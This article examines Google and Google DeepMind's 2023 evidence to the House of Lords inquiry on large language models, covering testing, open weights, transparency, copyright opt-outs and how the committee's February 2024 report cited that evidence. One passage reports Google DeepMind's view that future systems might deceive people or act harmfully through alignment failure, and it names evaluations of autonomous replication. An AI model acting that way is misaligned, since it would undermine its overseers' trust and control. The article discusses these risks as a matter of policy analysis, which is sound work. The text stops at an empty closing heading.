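# Google and Google DeepMind's Evidence to the House of Lords Inquiry on Large Language Models (2023)

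## The inquiry and UK policy on AI in 2023

In 2023 Google and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google owns, gave evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They sent a joint written submission, which Parliament published under the reference LLM0095. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, then answered questions at a public hearing on 21 November. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee drew on both in its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. The UK had no general law on AI at the time, and ministers were still working out how far they could rely on the goodwill of AI companies.

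### The committee and its questions

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. Much of its investigative work happens in select committees, cross-party groups that study a subject and recommend changes. They can summon witnesses and papers, according to the UK Parliament's *Select committee inquiries*, but they cannot make law. The Electoral Reform Society notes in *What is a Select Committee?* that they also cannot enforce their recommendations. The government must reply, and guidance from the UK Parliament sets a normal limit of two months. A committee's influence therefore depends on the strength of its case and on who takes it up.

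Committees take written and oral evidence. An organisation drafts written evidence in its own time and decides which questions to answer and at what length. At an oral hearing, members choose the questions and can press a witness who avoids one. Hearings in this inquiry were public and webcast, and the corrected transcripts number every question. The transcript of the first hearing, which the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published as *Large language models* (2023), covers questions 1 to 11. Ghahramani appeared with the head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, and their hearing covers questions 95 to 111. In both written and oral evidence, a company describes its own conduct, and the committee had no laboratory to check those descriptions.

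Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, opened the inquiry on 7 July 2023 and set a deadline of 5 September for submissions. In the launch notice, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), she warned against letting the most frightening predictions distract from more pressing concerns, and said she wanted clarity about "who wields power as these models develop". The committee looked only one to three years ahead. It chose language models because they were a fairly contained case study of generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text, images or other media.

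By the end of the inquiry, committee members had heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. They had also met small businesses at the offices of the software firm Intuit. On 12 December they visited Google, where the company's health team gave talks, demonstrated language model tools and took questions. The visit was one of three ways Google gave the committee information, but it dealt with medicine rather than regulation.

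The call for evidence, which the committee reprinted as an appendix to its report, put six main questions to anyone who wished to write in:

1. How will large language models develop over three years, and what would make such forecasts more trustworthy?
2. Which opportunities and risks matter most in that period, and how should one think about risk in the first place?
3. Does the government's existing AI policy deal adequately with these models, or do they need rules of their own? What follows if open-source models spread?
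4. Do the UK's regulators have the skills and money to respond? The committee had four in mind, covering communications, competition, data protection and financial services.
5. What could be done, with or without regulation, at which stage of a model's life would it work best, and how could government avoid unintended consequences?
6. How does the UK's approach compare with those of the EU, the US and China, and what would happen if their rules diverged?

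The list does not include copyright. In its introductory text, the committee mentioned only that rights over training data were uncertain, but it later devoted a whole chapter of its report to copyright.

### Terms in the evidence

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Developers often follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that improves the model or fits it to a particular task. Because training rewards plausible text rather than true statements, LLMs sometimes invent facts, a fault known as hallucination. Developers cannot always trace how an input led to an output, and nobody can determine what a model is capable of just by inspecting it. This is a large part of why safety testing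 involves observing what the model does.

One such method is red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail or cause harm. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) distinguishes it from model evaluations such as benchmarks, which yield numbers that others can reproduce easily. A benchmark can show how often a model answers chemistry questions correctly, while a red team might discover that an odd phrasing gets the model to explain something it should refuse to explain. *AI Red Teaming* (2023), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, describes a cycle in which developers use the findings to build safeguards and then rerun their evaluations. Who does the testing matters as much as the method, and in 2023 developers did most of the testing themselves.

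"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because a rival releases a better one. Any rule that applies only to frontier models therefore needs someone to keep updating which models it covers.

Language models range from "open" to "closed". At the open end, a developer releases much of the model, often including the trained weights, for others to use and alter. At the closed end, outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own service, if at all. The committee preferred the term "open access" to "open source" because people disagree about what "open source" covers. It also reprinted a chart by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The chart classed Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher as "fully closed".

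The main safety concern about releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them once they are public. Users may also be able to remove the safeguards, whereas a company that runs a closed model can quickly withdraw it or add a filter. The UK government set out these concerns in October 2023 but added that open models greatly benefit researchers, including those who work on safety, and that these benefits may sometimes outweigh the danger.

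### Policy from March to November

On 29 March 2023 ministers published a White Paper, a formal statement of policy plans. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) rests on five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability, to an appropriate degree
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful outcome and have it put right

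Ministers gave these principles no legal force at first. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, were to apply them in their own sectors, while a central government team monitored risks and looked for gaps. The government expected to place a duty on regulators later to take account of the principles, but said it might drop this plan if the voluntary approach worked.

The government planned to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave the example of a chatbot, which carries very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. This approach makes sense for a hospital or a bank, but it fits the developer of a general-purpose model less well, because the model can be used in every sector and the developer answers to no single sector's regulator. This problem prompted the committee's third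 question.

A taskforce on foundation models, the broad family of adaptable models that includes LLMs, accompanied the White Paper. It began largely as an industrial project. When the UK government announced its funding in April, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers spoke of building national capability and bringing the technology into public services, with safety as the way to win trust. By September the taskforce's emphasis had shifted to the technology's dangers. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, argued in its *first progress report*, published on 7 September 2023, that a neutral third party had to evaluate the most advanced models, or companies would be "marking their own homework". The taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce the same day.

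The taskforce was still small. Hogarth told the committee on 12 September that he had ten people with real frontier expertise, as Computer Weekly reported in *Lords begin inquiry into large language models*. At the same hearing, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, compared the taskforce's £100 million, spread over five years, with the roughly £7 billion that the UK's main research funder spends each year.

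A team of that size could do little without the companies' cooperation. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, on 12 June, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Six days later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* repeated the phrase and named the taskforce as the recipient.

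Because of the "or", a company could arguably keep its promise by giving officials priority access to a model already on the market. Sunak named no models or dates, and he did not say whether researchers would have access to the models' internals or only query them through the same interface as paying customers. A week after the speech, The Next Web reported that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share (*UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword*, 2023).

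Hogarth's September report described the commitment more strongly, as "deep model access" that would leave his researchers unconstrained in their evaluations. The October paper on emerging processes shows what deep access might involve. It suggests that outside evaluators should have enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions without the safety features, so that they can see what a user who defeated those features would find. But the government presented all of this as options for companies to consider, not as requirements. Pre-deployment access (outside testing before a model's public release) remained a matter for each company to settle with the taskforce.

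The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement of what leaders and companies agreed on the second day, lists Google and Google DeepMind as participants. The participants accepted that developers should assess the risks of new frontier models before and after deployment. Governments also recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". This wording arguably gave the UK a stronger case for having Google DeepMind's models evaluated than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Sunak called the outcome a historic agreement on testing, though the statement does not commit any company to hand over a particular model.

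On the same day the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute took over the safety research and evaluations, while the work on public services stayed in the technology department, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, welcomed the launch.

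Google's written evidence was due two days before the taskforce publicly turned to frontier risk and two months before the institute existed. Ghahramani spoke nineteen days after the summit, by which time outside testing had become the centre of British AI policy.

### What Google had at stake

In April 2023 Google merged its research team Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, and put Hassabis in charge. Sunak cited the decision in his June speech as a reason for other technology firms to choose Britain, so Google came to Parliament both as a valued investor and as a company that might be regulated. It was also trying to catch up with OpenAI. Google had opened its chatbot Bard to British and American users in March, and in May it announced PaLM 2, the LLM that Bard then ran on. It offered both through its own services and did not release the weights. In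 July it founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Google had invested. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee later listed the Forum among the groups representing market leaders, along with the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM that favoured open science. Google's arguments about safety therefore had a commercial side, though this does not make them wrong. Limits on releasing weights would have hurt Meta far more than Google, but compulsory tests before release would have applied to Google's own next model.

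## What Google and Google DeepMind told the committee in 2023

The full text of LLM0095 was not available, so this account relies on the report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee cites the submission on several points, usually alongside others that agreed with it. According to these submissions, LLMs still invented facts, showed bias, repeated private data and struggled with tasks that have several steps, though research was likely to bring some improvement within three years. Developers would also find better ways to connect LLMs to email, web search and other tools. The committee also described Google's own position on open models, which is discussed below.

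Ghahramani's answers at the hearing of 21 November are much fuller. The transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), describes him as a company executive and Cambridge professor who had led the government's independent review of computing resources. OpenAI was also due to give evidence, but its board had dismissed its chief executive four days earlier and nobody came. The only other witness was Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, who joined by video from Germany. The two men agreed on much, but where they differed, Andrulis tended to argue as the head of a small company in a market of very large ones.

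Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written for ministers rather than the committee, adds detail. The technology secretary had asked the company in September how it handled safety in seven areas, and it published this reply on 27 October, just before the Bletchley summit. In places, the reply is franker than anything Ghahramani told the Lords.

### Present and longer-term risks

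Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked what warning signs to look for. She said medicine and biology had agreed terms, risk registers and working indicators, while AI seemed to have none. Ghahramani said companies and governments had to address present and longer-term risks at the same time. He listed bias, misinformation and disinformation, toxic content and phishing as present risks. He then described a model that could access someone's bank account and book them a flight, which could "go terribly wrong". Developers were starting to build LLMs into systems that take actions, and he thought they had to assess the risks carefully before releasing these systems.

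He also cited a taxonomy of language-model risks that DeepMind had produced in 2021. In that paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six groups:

- **Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity:** for example, a model that repeats stereotypes or works worse for some groups of people.
- **Information hazards:** a model leaks private data, or helps someone infer it.
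- **Misinformation harms:** false or misleading output leads people astray, as with bad medical advice.
- **Malicious uses:** people use a model for fraud, disinformation or cyberattacks.
- **Human-computer interaction harms:** users trust a human-sounding system too much, or it manipulates them.
- **Automation, access and environmental harms:** these include lost or worse jobs, unequal access to the benefits, and the energy that models consume.

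A taxonomy of this kind helps a developer know where to look for risks, but it doesn't provide the measurable sign of approaching danger that Fraser had asked for. It also has no category for a system that escapes human control. Google DeepMind went further in its summit response, writing that future systems might plausibly carry out cyberattacks, deceive people or help develop biological and chemical weapons, and that a failure of alignment (the effort to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend) might lead a model to do harm that nobody wanted. Ghahramani mentioned none of this to the committee, so the longer-term part of his position had little substance.

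Fraser twice asked him how soon companies and governments should agree safety standards. He hoped the AI Safety Institute would be "up and running quickly" and said Google was already working on the problem internally, but he gave no date and proposed no standard. Andrulis said that models had already done things some of the best researchers had thought impossible, and that nobody was completely sure they had everything under control. He also complained that people used the word "risk" for everything from a rude word to automated blackmail.

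The most detailed exchange about a present risk concerned hallucination. Lord Kamall asked whether the fix would be in the algorithm or in a filter at the end. Ghahramani said that even humans sometimes cannot agree on facts, so Google put much of its effort into attribution, which means linking an answer to sources that the user can check. Bard had a button for looking up an answer on Google. It also showed several drafts, which sometimes contradicted one another, to teach users not to rely on it completely. He later described an automatic fact-checker that would remove whatever the sources did not support from a first draft within a few seconds. He said larger models hallucinated a bit less, but making models larger was not the answer.

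Andrulis thought the problem was more fundamental, because the training itself has nothing to do with truth. Developers could train a model to answer "I don't know", but he called that "a bit of a hack". Ghahramani's remedies are consistent with this view, since nearly all of them operate outside the model. Those already in Bard left most of the checking to the user.

### Testing before and after release

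Ghahramani told the committee that Google used both internal and external red teams, and that it was "incredibly valuable" to have a third party such as the AI Safety Institute assess models. Fraser asked whether anyone could have enough confidence in self-testing or red teaming before release. Ghahramani did not answer her question, but made the fair point that the work had to continue after release as well. He said people type queries into Google Search about making bombs or mixing a drug with a medical condition, and that these queries carry real risks.

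The summit response contains a plainer answer. Evaluations indicate how a model is performing, Google DeepMind wrote, but "should not be relied on as a failsafe". The company gave several reasons:

- A model's abilities can grow quickly, so tests may lag behind them.
- There are many ways to test for something like bias, and no agreement on which is right.
- Somebody has to decide what score is safe enough, and that is a value judgement.
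- When developers start aiming at a score, it stops being a good measure (an effect known as Goodhart's law).
- Some tests are hard to run for practical or legal reasons, for instance in a working biology laboratory.

The same document describes how testing informed decisions. When researchers proposed a model that might pose risks, a dedicated team worked with them on an ethics and safety assessment, which they updated during development. The model was also evaluated at various checkpoints, and its developers used some of these evaluations to improve it. Other staff ran held-out evaluations, which are kept separate from development so that nobody can tune the model to pass them, and outside testers looked for problems the company had missed. The results went to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of Google DeepMind's senior leaders, which recommended whether to go ahead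 and on what conditions.

Insiders therefore judged the importance of any faults that outsiders found. Ghahramani's testimony fits this arrangement, since he spoke of collaborating with the institute and did not suggest that it should be able to delay a release.

For the language models then in use, the tests concentrated on content safety, fairness and inclusion. Google DeepMind was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" (roughly, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help). The company thought its current models were unlikely to need the new tests. It may well have been right, but some of the tests that could have confirmed this did not exist yet.

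The company was considering a three-stage scheme for later models. Before training, staff would assign a model to a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving a margin for error. During training, they would check that it was not doing much better than predicted. Afterwards, they would apply the safeguards for its category, and anyone who wanted to relax them would have to take the evidence to an expert committee. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the person seeking weaker safeguards. But the company described the scheme as exploratory and published no thresholds, so an outsider could not have used it to categorise a model.

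Ghahramani had said that testing had to continue after release but gave little argument for it. Google DeepMind also explained that developers sometimes discover what a model can do only when it is in wide use. The company therefore paid outsiders who reported flaws, and that summer it had let hackers test its models at the DEF CON security conference.

On the promise of access Sunak had announced in June, the company wrote that it was working with the taskforce on "structured model access for selected researchers" and was giving such access to one of its leading models. It did not name the model or mention any access before release. This sounds much narrower than the "deep model access" Hogarth had described in September.

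### Open models

Baroness Stowell began the hearing by asking both witnesses whether their organisations were open or closed. Ghahramani said the answer was "unfortunately a bit complex". He said Google had built itself on open-source software and had released many open models, but not all of its models were open, and there were good reasons to be cautious about which ones to release. He rejected a simple split between open and closed, saying that a company could also give regulators and the public sector access through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers.

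He didn't say at that point what the good reasons were, but the written submission was clearer. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Google and Microsoft both said that they generally supported open access technologies, but that powerful, openly available LLMs posed such serious security risks that more guardrails were needed. Google DeepMind's summit response suggests why. The company wanted strong security around its weights so that dangerous capabilities would not "irreversibly proliferate", and for riskier models it was considering tracking every deployment so that it could roll them back. It was writing mainly about theft, but the same reasoning applies to deliberate release.

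The concrete argument Ghahramani gave the committee against releasing weights was about copyright. He said that people can do whatever they want with a model once it is released openly, and that it would be harder to protect the rights of content producers if every model had open weights. A developer can leave an author's work out when it next trains a model, but if it has released the weights, it can't do anything about the copies of the old version that people have already downloaded.

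Andrulis saw the drawbacks of closed models differently. Aleph Alpha published its methods and papers, and although it had not released all its trained models, it planned to become more open. He disliked the API access that Ghahramani had offered as a middle way. APIs keep crucial functions hidden, he said, and businesses come to depend on technology that they can never inspect or run on their own machines. He also recalled the early internet, when criminals and bomb-making manuals had seemed like good reasons to keep the network closed.

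The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the question for AI is how much a particular model adds to what criminals can already do, and we can't learn that from the history of the internet. His complaint about APIs is harder to dismiss. An API lets a regulator watch how a model behaves, but the company decides what the regulator can see and for how long. Nobody on the committee asked Ghahramani how powerful a model had to be before its weights became too dangerous to release, or who should decide. Without an answer, "caution" could mean almost anything from releasing nearly everything to releasing nothing.

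### Regulation and transparency

Ghahramani said AI is "too important a technology not to regulate" and also too important not to regulate well. He welcomed the British approach in the White Paper. He argued that people who understand transport should write the rules for self-driving cars, and that AI in medicine and finance likewise needs rules written by people who know those fields. He also wanted regulation to be proportionate, with less of it for entertainment, where the risks are smaller though "not non-existent". He said existing laws already cover many misuses of AI, but conceded that AI might let bad actors do harm on a scale that was not possible before. That concession is larger than he made it sound, because a regulator equipped to pursue occasional fraud may be overwhelmed by automated fraud even if the law itself is adequate.

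He added that innovation and regulation depended on each other, because governments could not regulate well without more research into safety. He also said Britain needed visas for skilled people and public investment in computing. He had immigrated to the UK in 1998, and he credited the review he had led with large investments in Edinburgh and Bristol.

Andrulis also wanted rules to depend on how a model is used, and he was more critical of regulating models regardless of use. The EU was about to do this for general-purpose models, which he thought put a heavy burden on developers. Tuning a model to behave in one approved way could badly limit it for other jobs. For example, a customer in the entertainment business may not care if a model is insulting or gets a fact wrong. He said Europe was already third behind the US and China, and was devoting creative energy to compliance when it needed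 that energy for innovation.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe objected when Andrulis gave business process design as an example of a use that needed lighter rules. She said that people who design business processes have built a great deal of bias into them, which is why Britain has anti-discrimination laws. Andrulis answered that he had meant processes such as how a web shop ships an order, and that a company is responsible for a discriminatory process whether or not it used AI. Harding's objection also applies to Ghahramani's position, though she did not put it to him, because a sector that looks harmless can involve decisions that could cause harm, such as whom an entertainment company hires.

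The clearest disagreement between the witnesses was about transparency. Andrulis thought it made sense to require developers to be open about their methods, and was surprised that the EU had not done so. When Lord Hall of Birkenhead raised this with Ghahramani, Ghahramani said that transparency was important but "not a panacea", because "systems are not models". Someone could know all of a model's hundreds of billions of weights and still not know how it would affect a user. Companies build a model into a larger system with its own guardrails, and what matters is how the whole system affects the public.

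This is correct about weights, and the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. But Lord Hall had asked about transparency and audits, and Andrulis had talked about methods and hidden functions; neither had proposed that regulators read the weights. A developer can also disclose where its training data came from, which tests it ran, the results, and where the model tends to fail. A hospital building a system on someone else's model needs this information and can't easily produce it alone. Google DeepMind had itself called sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "critical to enable their responsible use" a few weeks earlier, and took credit for helping to create model cards.

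Another difficulty with Ghahramani's argument is that some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can help someone make a weapon, every product built on it inherits the problem, and a thief who steals the weights gets that ability without the guardrails. Google DeepMind evidently accepted this, since it planned to sort models into risk categories before anyone had built a product on them, and it wrote that vulnerabilities had to be addressed in both the model and the product. Ghahramani's argument is a good reason to inspect whole systems as well as models, but it doesn't justify leaving models out.

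### Copyright

Baroness Featherstone, who declared an interest as a former creative, asked Ghahramani for Google's position on using copyrighted works to train LLMs. He said that the law was still evolving and that he was a researcher, not a copyright expert. He added that no register recorded the copyright status of everything on the web, so a company collecting web pages had no systematic way to check it. He also said Google cared about content providers because the health of the web depended on their being able to earn money from their work.

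His solution was to let publishers opt out. Many websites carry a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) should not visit. He said that Google and others abide by it and that Google had extended the system so that publishers could also keep their material out of the training of systems like Bard. In his view, this gave control to the people who made the content.

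Blocking crawlers from a website gives copyright owners limited control, because their works can be copied elsewhere. Andrulis, though he was defending opt-outs, gave the example of someone sending friends a passage from *Harry Potter* in an online chat. The passage ends up in a dataset that the chat company obtained legitimately, and it would still be there even if J. K. Rowling's publisher blocked every crawler from its own site. An opt-out also requires the owner to act, and it comes too late for models that have already been trained.

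Featherstone asked whether a model could unlearn a work if its owner won in court. Ghahramani said that it was not yet technically feasible to remove the whole effect of a piece of data. Training on a text makes small changes to many weights, which also hold what the model learned from everything else, so there is no single place to delete it from. Members of his team had organised a workshop on the problem. He added that companies regularly retrain their models on fresh data and can respect new opt-outs when they do. An owner who opts out must therefore wait for the next model, and the old one may remain in use.

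Lord Kamall then read out a proposal from rightsholders that developers should keep records of the copyrighted works they had trained on and let the owners consult those records. Ghahramani thought this was technically challenging and said that was why Google had chosen the simpler approach of opt-outs. Andrulis agreed that requiring developers to let owners search for their material and demand its removal would be a "massive hindrance", especially for small companies.

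In its summit response, Google DeepMind wrote that any of its staff who wanted to use data for research, including training frontier models, had to apply to a dedicated team. The data was then reviewed for its "origins, content and licence", and the team catalogued and stored whatever it approved. This complicates Ghahramani's answer but doesn't disprove it, because a catalogue of datasets is much less detailed than a list of every protected work inside them. It does suggest a more modest kind of record, which nobody raised at the hearing. A crawler has to know the address of each page it fetches, so a developer could let owners search those addresses without first working out who owns what. The search would miss the copied *Harry Potter* passage, but it would show a newspaper whether a company had collected its website.

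Featherstone also asked about alternatives to scraping the web. Ghahramani said that smaller, high-quality datasets worked well for specialised models, in medicine for example, but that general models got better with more data. He said text written by other models was not good enough yet, and those models would also have needed training data, which he called "a chicken and egg problem". According to the summit response, Google DeepMind used some data licensed from third parties alongside publicly available material.

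He had also told members that many creators were excited about AI tools. Baroness Stowell asked whether his answer to people worried about their work was therefore to "suck it up". He said it was not, and that creators had valid concerns. When she pressed him, he called the concerns "very valid" if a model reproduced someone's work exactly, which Google tried to prevent but did not always find easy to prevent. Rightsholders objected more broadly to companies using their work for training without permission, whatever the model later produced. He had offered them only the opt-out in response to that objection.

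## How the committee's February 2024 report used the evidence

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited LLM0095 in 15 of the 435 footnotes in its report, and Ghahramani's answers in another six. This was fairly typical for a large organisation. The committee cited Microsoft's submission in 13 footnotes and the Alan Turing Institute's in 16. None of the report's 61 numbered conclusions and recommendations rests on Google's evidence alone.

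### What the committee cited Google for

The table below classifies the report's citations of Google's evidence by how the committee used them. A citation counts as technical description if the sentence describes the technology or its market. It counts as evidence of a position if the committee was reporting Google's opinion, and as support if the committee combined Google's evidence with that of other witnesses to back a finding.

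| Purpose of the citation | LLM0095 (footnotes) | Ghahramani (footnotes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical description | 6 (10, 21, 32, 34, 35, 44) | 2 (40, 89) | 8 |
| Evidence of the company's position | 4 (51, 236, 283, 342) | 4 (139, 395, 414, 430) | 8 |
| Support for a finding or recommendation | 5 (5, 219, 235, 286, 288) | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 21 |

Some of these could go in another row. For instance, footnote 236 reports Google's opinion of open models, but the committee reached a similar conclusion three paragraphs later.

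The technical citations mostly support uncontroversial statements, for example that LLMs learn to predict sequences and that developers of closed models publish less about them. The five citations in the last group matter more because they support the committee's preference for policies that encourage responsible innovation, its view that catastrophes were unlikely within three years, its concern about the spread of open models, and its support for international work on AI (two footnotes).

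All five of those footnotes also cite other witnesses, so we can't tell how much Google's evidence contributed. The same is true of most of the technical citations. Only footnotes 236 and 283 cite LLM0095 alone. Footnote 283 supports only the remark that Google DeepMind held "similar views" to techUK, a trade body that wanted Britain to follow its own proportionate, risk-based approach to regulation. Footnote 236 contains the only words the committee quoted from the submission. Google DeepMind had written that people can get round any safeguards once a model is openly available, and that "the proliferation of capabilities is irreversible".

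Ghahramani's citations are easier to check, because the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a transcript of his hearing. The committee represented his support for opt-outs accurately, but the other five citations are looser:

- **Training data (footnote 40):** The committee reported his worry that machine-generated text could degrade the quality of information. It put this beside a forecast from the research group Epoch that developers would run out of good public data within three years, but left out his statement that Google was not currently limited by the amount of data.
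- **Medicine (footnote 89):** The committee cited him for the use of LLMs to analyse patient records and help with diagnosis. He had mentioned neither. He had described Med-PaLM 2, a Google model that answers medical questions, and had said that turning it into a product carried many risks.
- **Computing (footnote 139):** According to the committee, he said that £900 million announced in March and £500 million announced in November gave Britain the right "ingredients" for innovation. The committee's source for the £500 million carries the date 23 November, two days after he spoke. The committee had also just cited the review of computing that he led, without telling readers that it was his.
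- **Copying (footnote 395):** The committee quoted him as saying that Google takes measures to stop its models reproducing creators' work. It ended the quotation just before he added "but even that can be challenging".
- **Records of training data (footnote 430):** The committee wrote that "Google DeepMind" thought such records would be technically challenging. Ghahramani had begun that answer by saying he was not an expert.

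None of these differences changes a recommendation. But the shortened quotation on copying makes Google sound more in control of the problem than its witness thought it was, and in the last example the report presents a researcher's tentative opinion as a company's objection.

### From Google's warning to a recommendation on competition

Google and Microsoft called for more guardrails on powerful open models, and other witnesses disagreed. The committee summarised the two companies' position in one sentence with one footnote, so we can't tell which wording came from which company.

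The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard the opposite case on 8 November. Moez Draief, who ran the open-source AI company Mozilla.ai, pointed out that open software already underpins cloud computing and most web browsers. He said that "security through secrecy and obscurity is not the way forward", and he thought that letting many people examine a model would uncover faults that a few engineers at one company would miss.

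Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who had previously worked at DeepMind, put more weight on documentation and access for researchers. She said querying a model through an API might not be enough for someone trying to reduce its bias. This is a good objection to the API access Ghahramani suggested thirteen days later. Solaiman also said Hugging Face could remove some model weights from its platform, though this wouldn't affect copies people already had.

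Adriano Koshiyama of the audit firm Holistic AI gave an example that counts against Draief's argument. Researchers had shown that freely available facial recognition models were biased by race, gender and age, yet nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them. Finding a fault helps only if somebody has a reason to fix it. The committee used Koshiyama's point when discussing bias but left it out of its chapter on open and closed models, where it would have challenged the advocates of openness more directly.

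At the same hearing, Baroness Harding asked whether both sides were simply arguing for their own commercial interests. Solaiman, who worked in industry herself, accepted that regulators should be somewhat sceptical of anyone from industry. Hugging Face and Stability AI, a developer of open models, had as much to gain from openness as Google had from caution. The committee noted that witnesses' interests partly shaped their arguments, and it treated neither side as neutral.

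Ben Brooks of Stability AI made the argument that most influenced the recommendation. He said weak competition policy had left the world with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers. He wanted the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, had concluded that a healthy market needed both open and closed models at the frontier.

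The committee recommended that the government make "market competition an explicit policy objective", which is very close to Brooks's wording but omits "open innovation". It also asked the government to work with the competition regulator to keep the market under close review. The committee did not want ministers to favour open models over closed ones, or the reverse, but said new rules should not stifle "low-risk" open providers. That wording leaves room for the guardrails that Google and Microsoft wanted on more powerful models, though the committee did not say what counts as low-risk.

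Google's warning had more effect on the chapter about risk, where the committee found a credible security risk from the rapid spread of highly capable open models. The committee rejected a ban as disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways to track models after release and to review whether developers could safely publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. It also observed that closed models can leak through hacking, espionage or disgruntled employees. Google would have had little reason to object to this. But Ian Hogarth and others had raised the same concern about open models, so the finding can't be credited to Google in particular.

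In its chapter on open models, the committee wrote that it had heard a case for incentives to help a few firms, "such as Google DeepMind", work at the cutting edge of research. It cited answers by Draief and Andrulis, but neither answer mentions Google DeepMind or such incentives. Draief said in his answer that Britain benefits from open source because it lacks big technology companies of its own.

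### Sector regulation

The committee agreed with Google here. It supported the White Paper's reliance on existing regulators, thought Britain should not copy the EU, the US or China, and decided that the technology was too new for extensive LLM-specific legislation.

The committee then examined whether the regulators could do the job, which Ghahramani had not discussed. It asked ten regulators about their staff. The medicines regulator had the equivalent of one and a half specialists in AI governance and two data scientists. The Bank of England and its supervisory arm had one and a half people on AI regulation, though 82 data scientists and a large working group could help them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with discrimination by AI systems, had no specialists in either category. The central government team meant to support all of them had 23 staff, and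 regulators who gave evidence in November did not know how it would operate.

Regulators therefore need more than knowledge of their sector to regulate AI in it. The committee recommended giving the main regulators standard powers to gather information and audit AI systems, with penalties strong enough to deter serious wrongdoing.

The committee also saw a difficulty with rules that apply only where people use a model. Zoë Webster of BT feared that her company would be held accountable for faults in a model when it had "no idea what data it was trained on". Her concern is a practical reason for transparency, about which Ghahramani had expressed doubts. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that regulators had limited capacity to tackle problems that began with the developer. The committee concluded that developers bear some responsibility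 for their products and asked for a legal review of how far that responsibility extends.

### Mandatory safety tests

The committee went well beyond Ghahramani's proposals on testing. He had welcomed collaboration with the AI Safety Institute, but the committee wanted the law to require tests for "high-risk high-impact models". It called long-term reliance on voluntary agreements "naïve".

The committee gave several reasons. The turmoil at OpenAI, which had kept the company from attending Ghahramani's hearing, showed that executives who make promises to government can lose their jobs suddenly. Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies, which were also likely to produce capable models. And it was unclear what power ministers had to block the release of a dangerous model or have it withdrawn. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, suggested that the developer of such a model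 might have broken an existing rule. This did not reassure the committee, because no safety benchmark was legally binding.

The committee wanted developers to share their test results with the government. It also wanted powers to make them follow safety recommendations, to suspend a release, and to order a recall or takedown if a model credibly threatened the public. These powers would give outsiders a say in release decisions, which Google DeepMind made at the time through its own internal council.

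The committee wrote that large technology firms had themselves led many of the calls for further action on testing, and footnote 342 lists LLM0095 among the sources to "see also", so this was not simply a defeat for Google. But the footnote doesn't show what kind of action Google wanted, and a company can favour more testing without wanting the government to be able to block its products.

Other witnesses saw practical problems. Koshiyama told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that people can agree fairly easily on what to measure, but much less easily on what result is acceptable. Draief warned that very onerous tests would leave the market to the few companies that could afford them. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, called testing before release "necessary but far from sufficient", because a model can behave in too many ways for anyone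 to check them all. Like Google, he also wanted monitoring after release. He expected that publishing independent results would encourage developers to compete on safety, as crash ratings do for carmakers.

The committee left the institute to decide which models the tests should cover, with advice from industry, regulators and civil society. It considered size, computing power, cost and capability as criteria, found that none was a perfect guide, and suggested a combination that could change over time. It also insisted that the tests should not create undue barriers for open developers.

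### Regulatory capture

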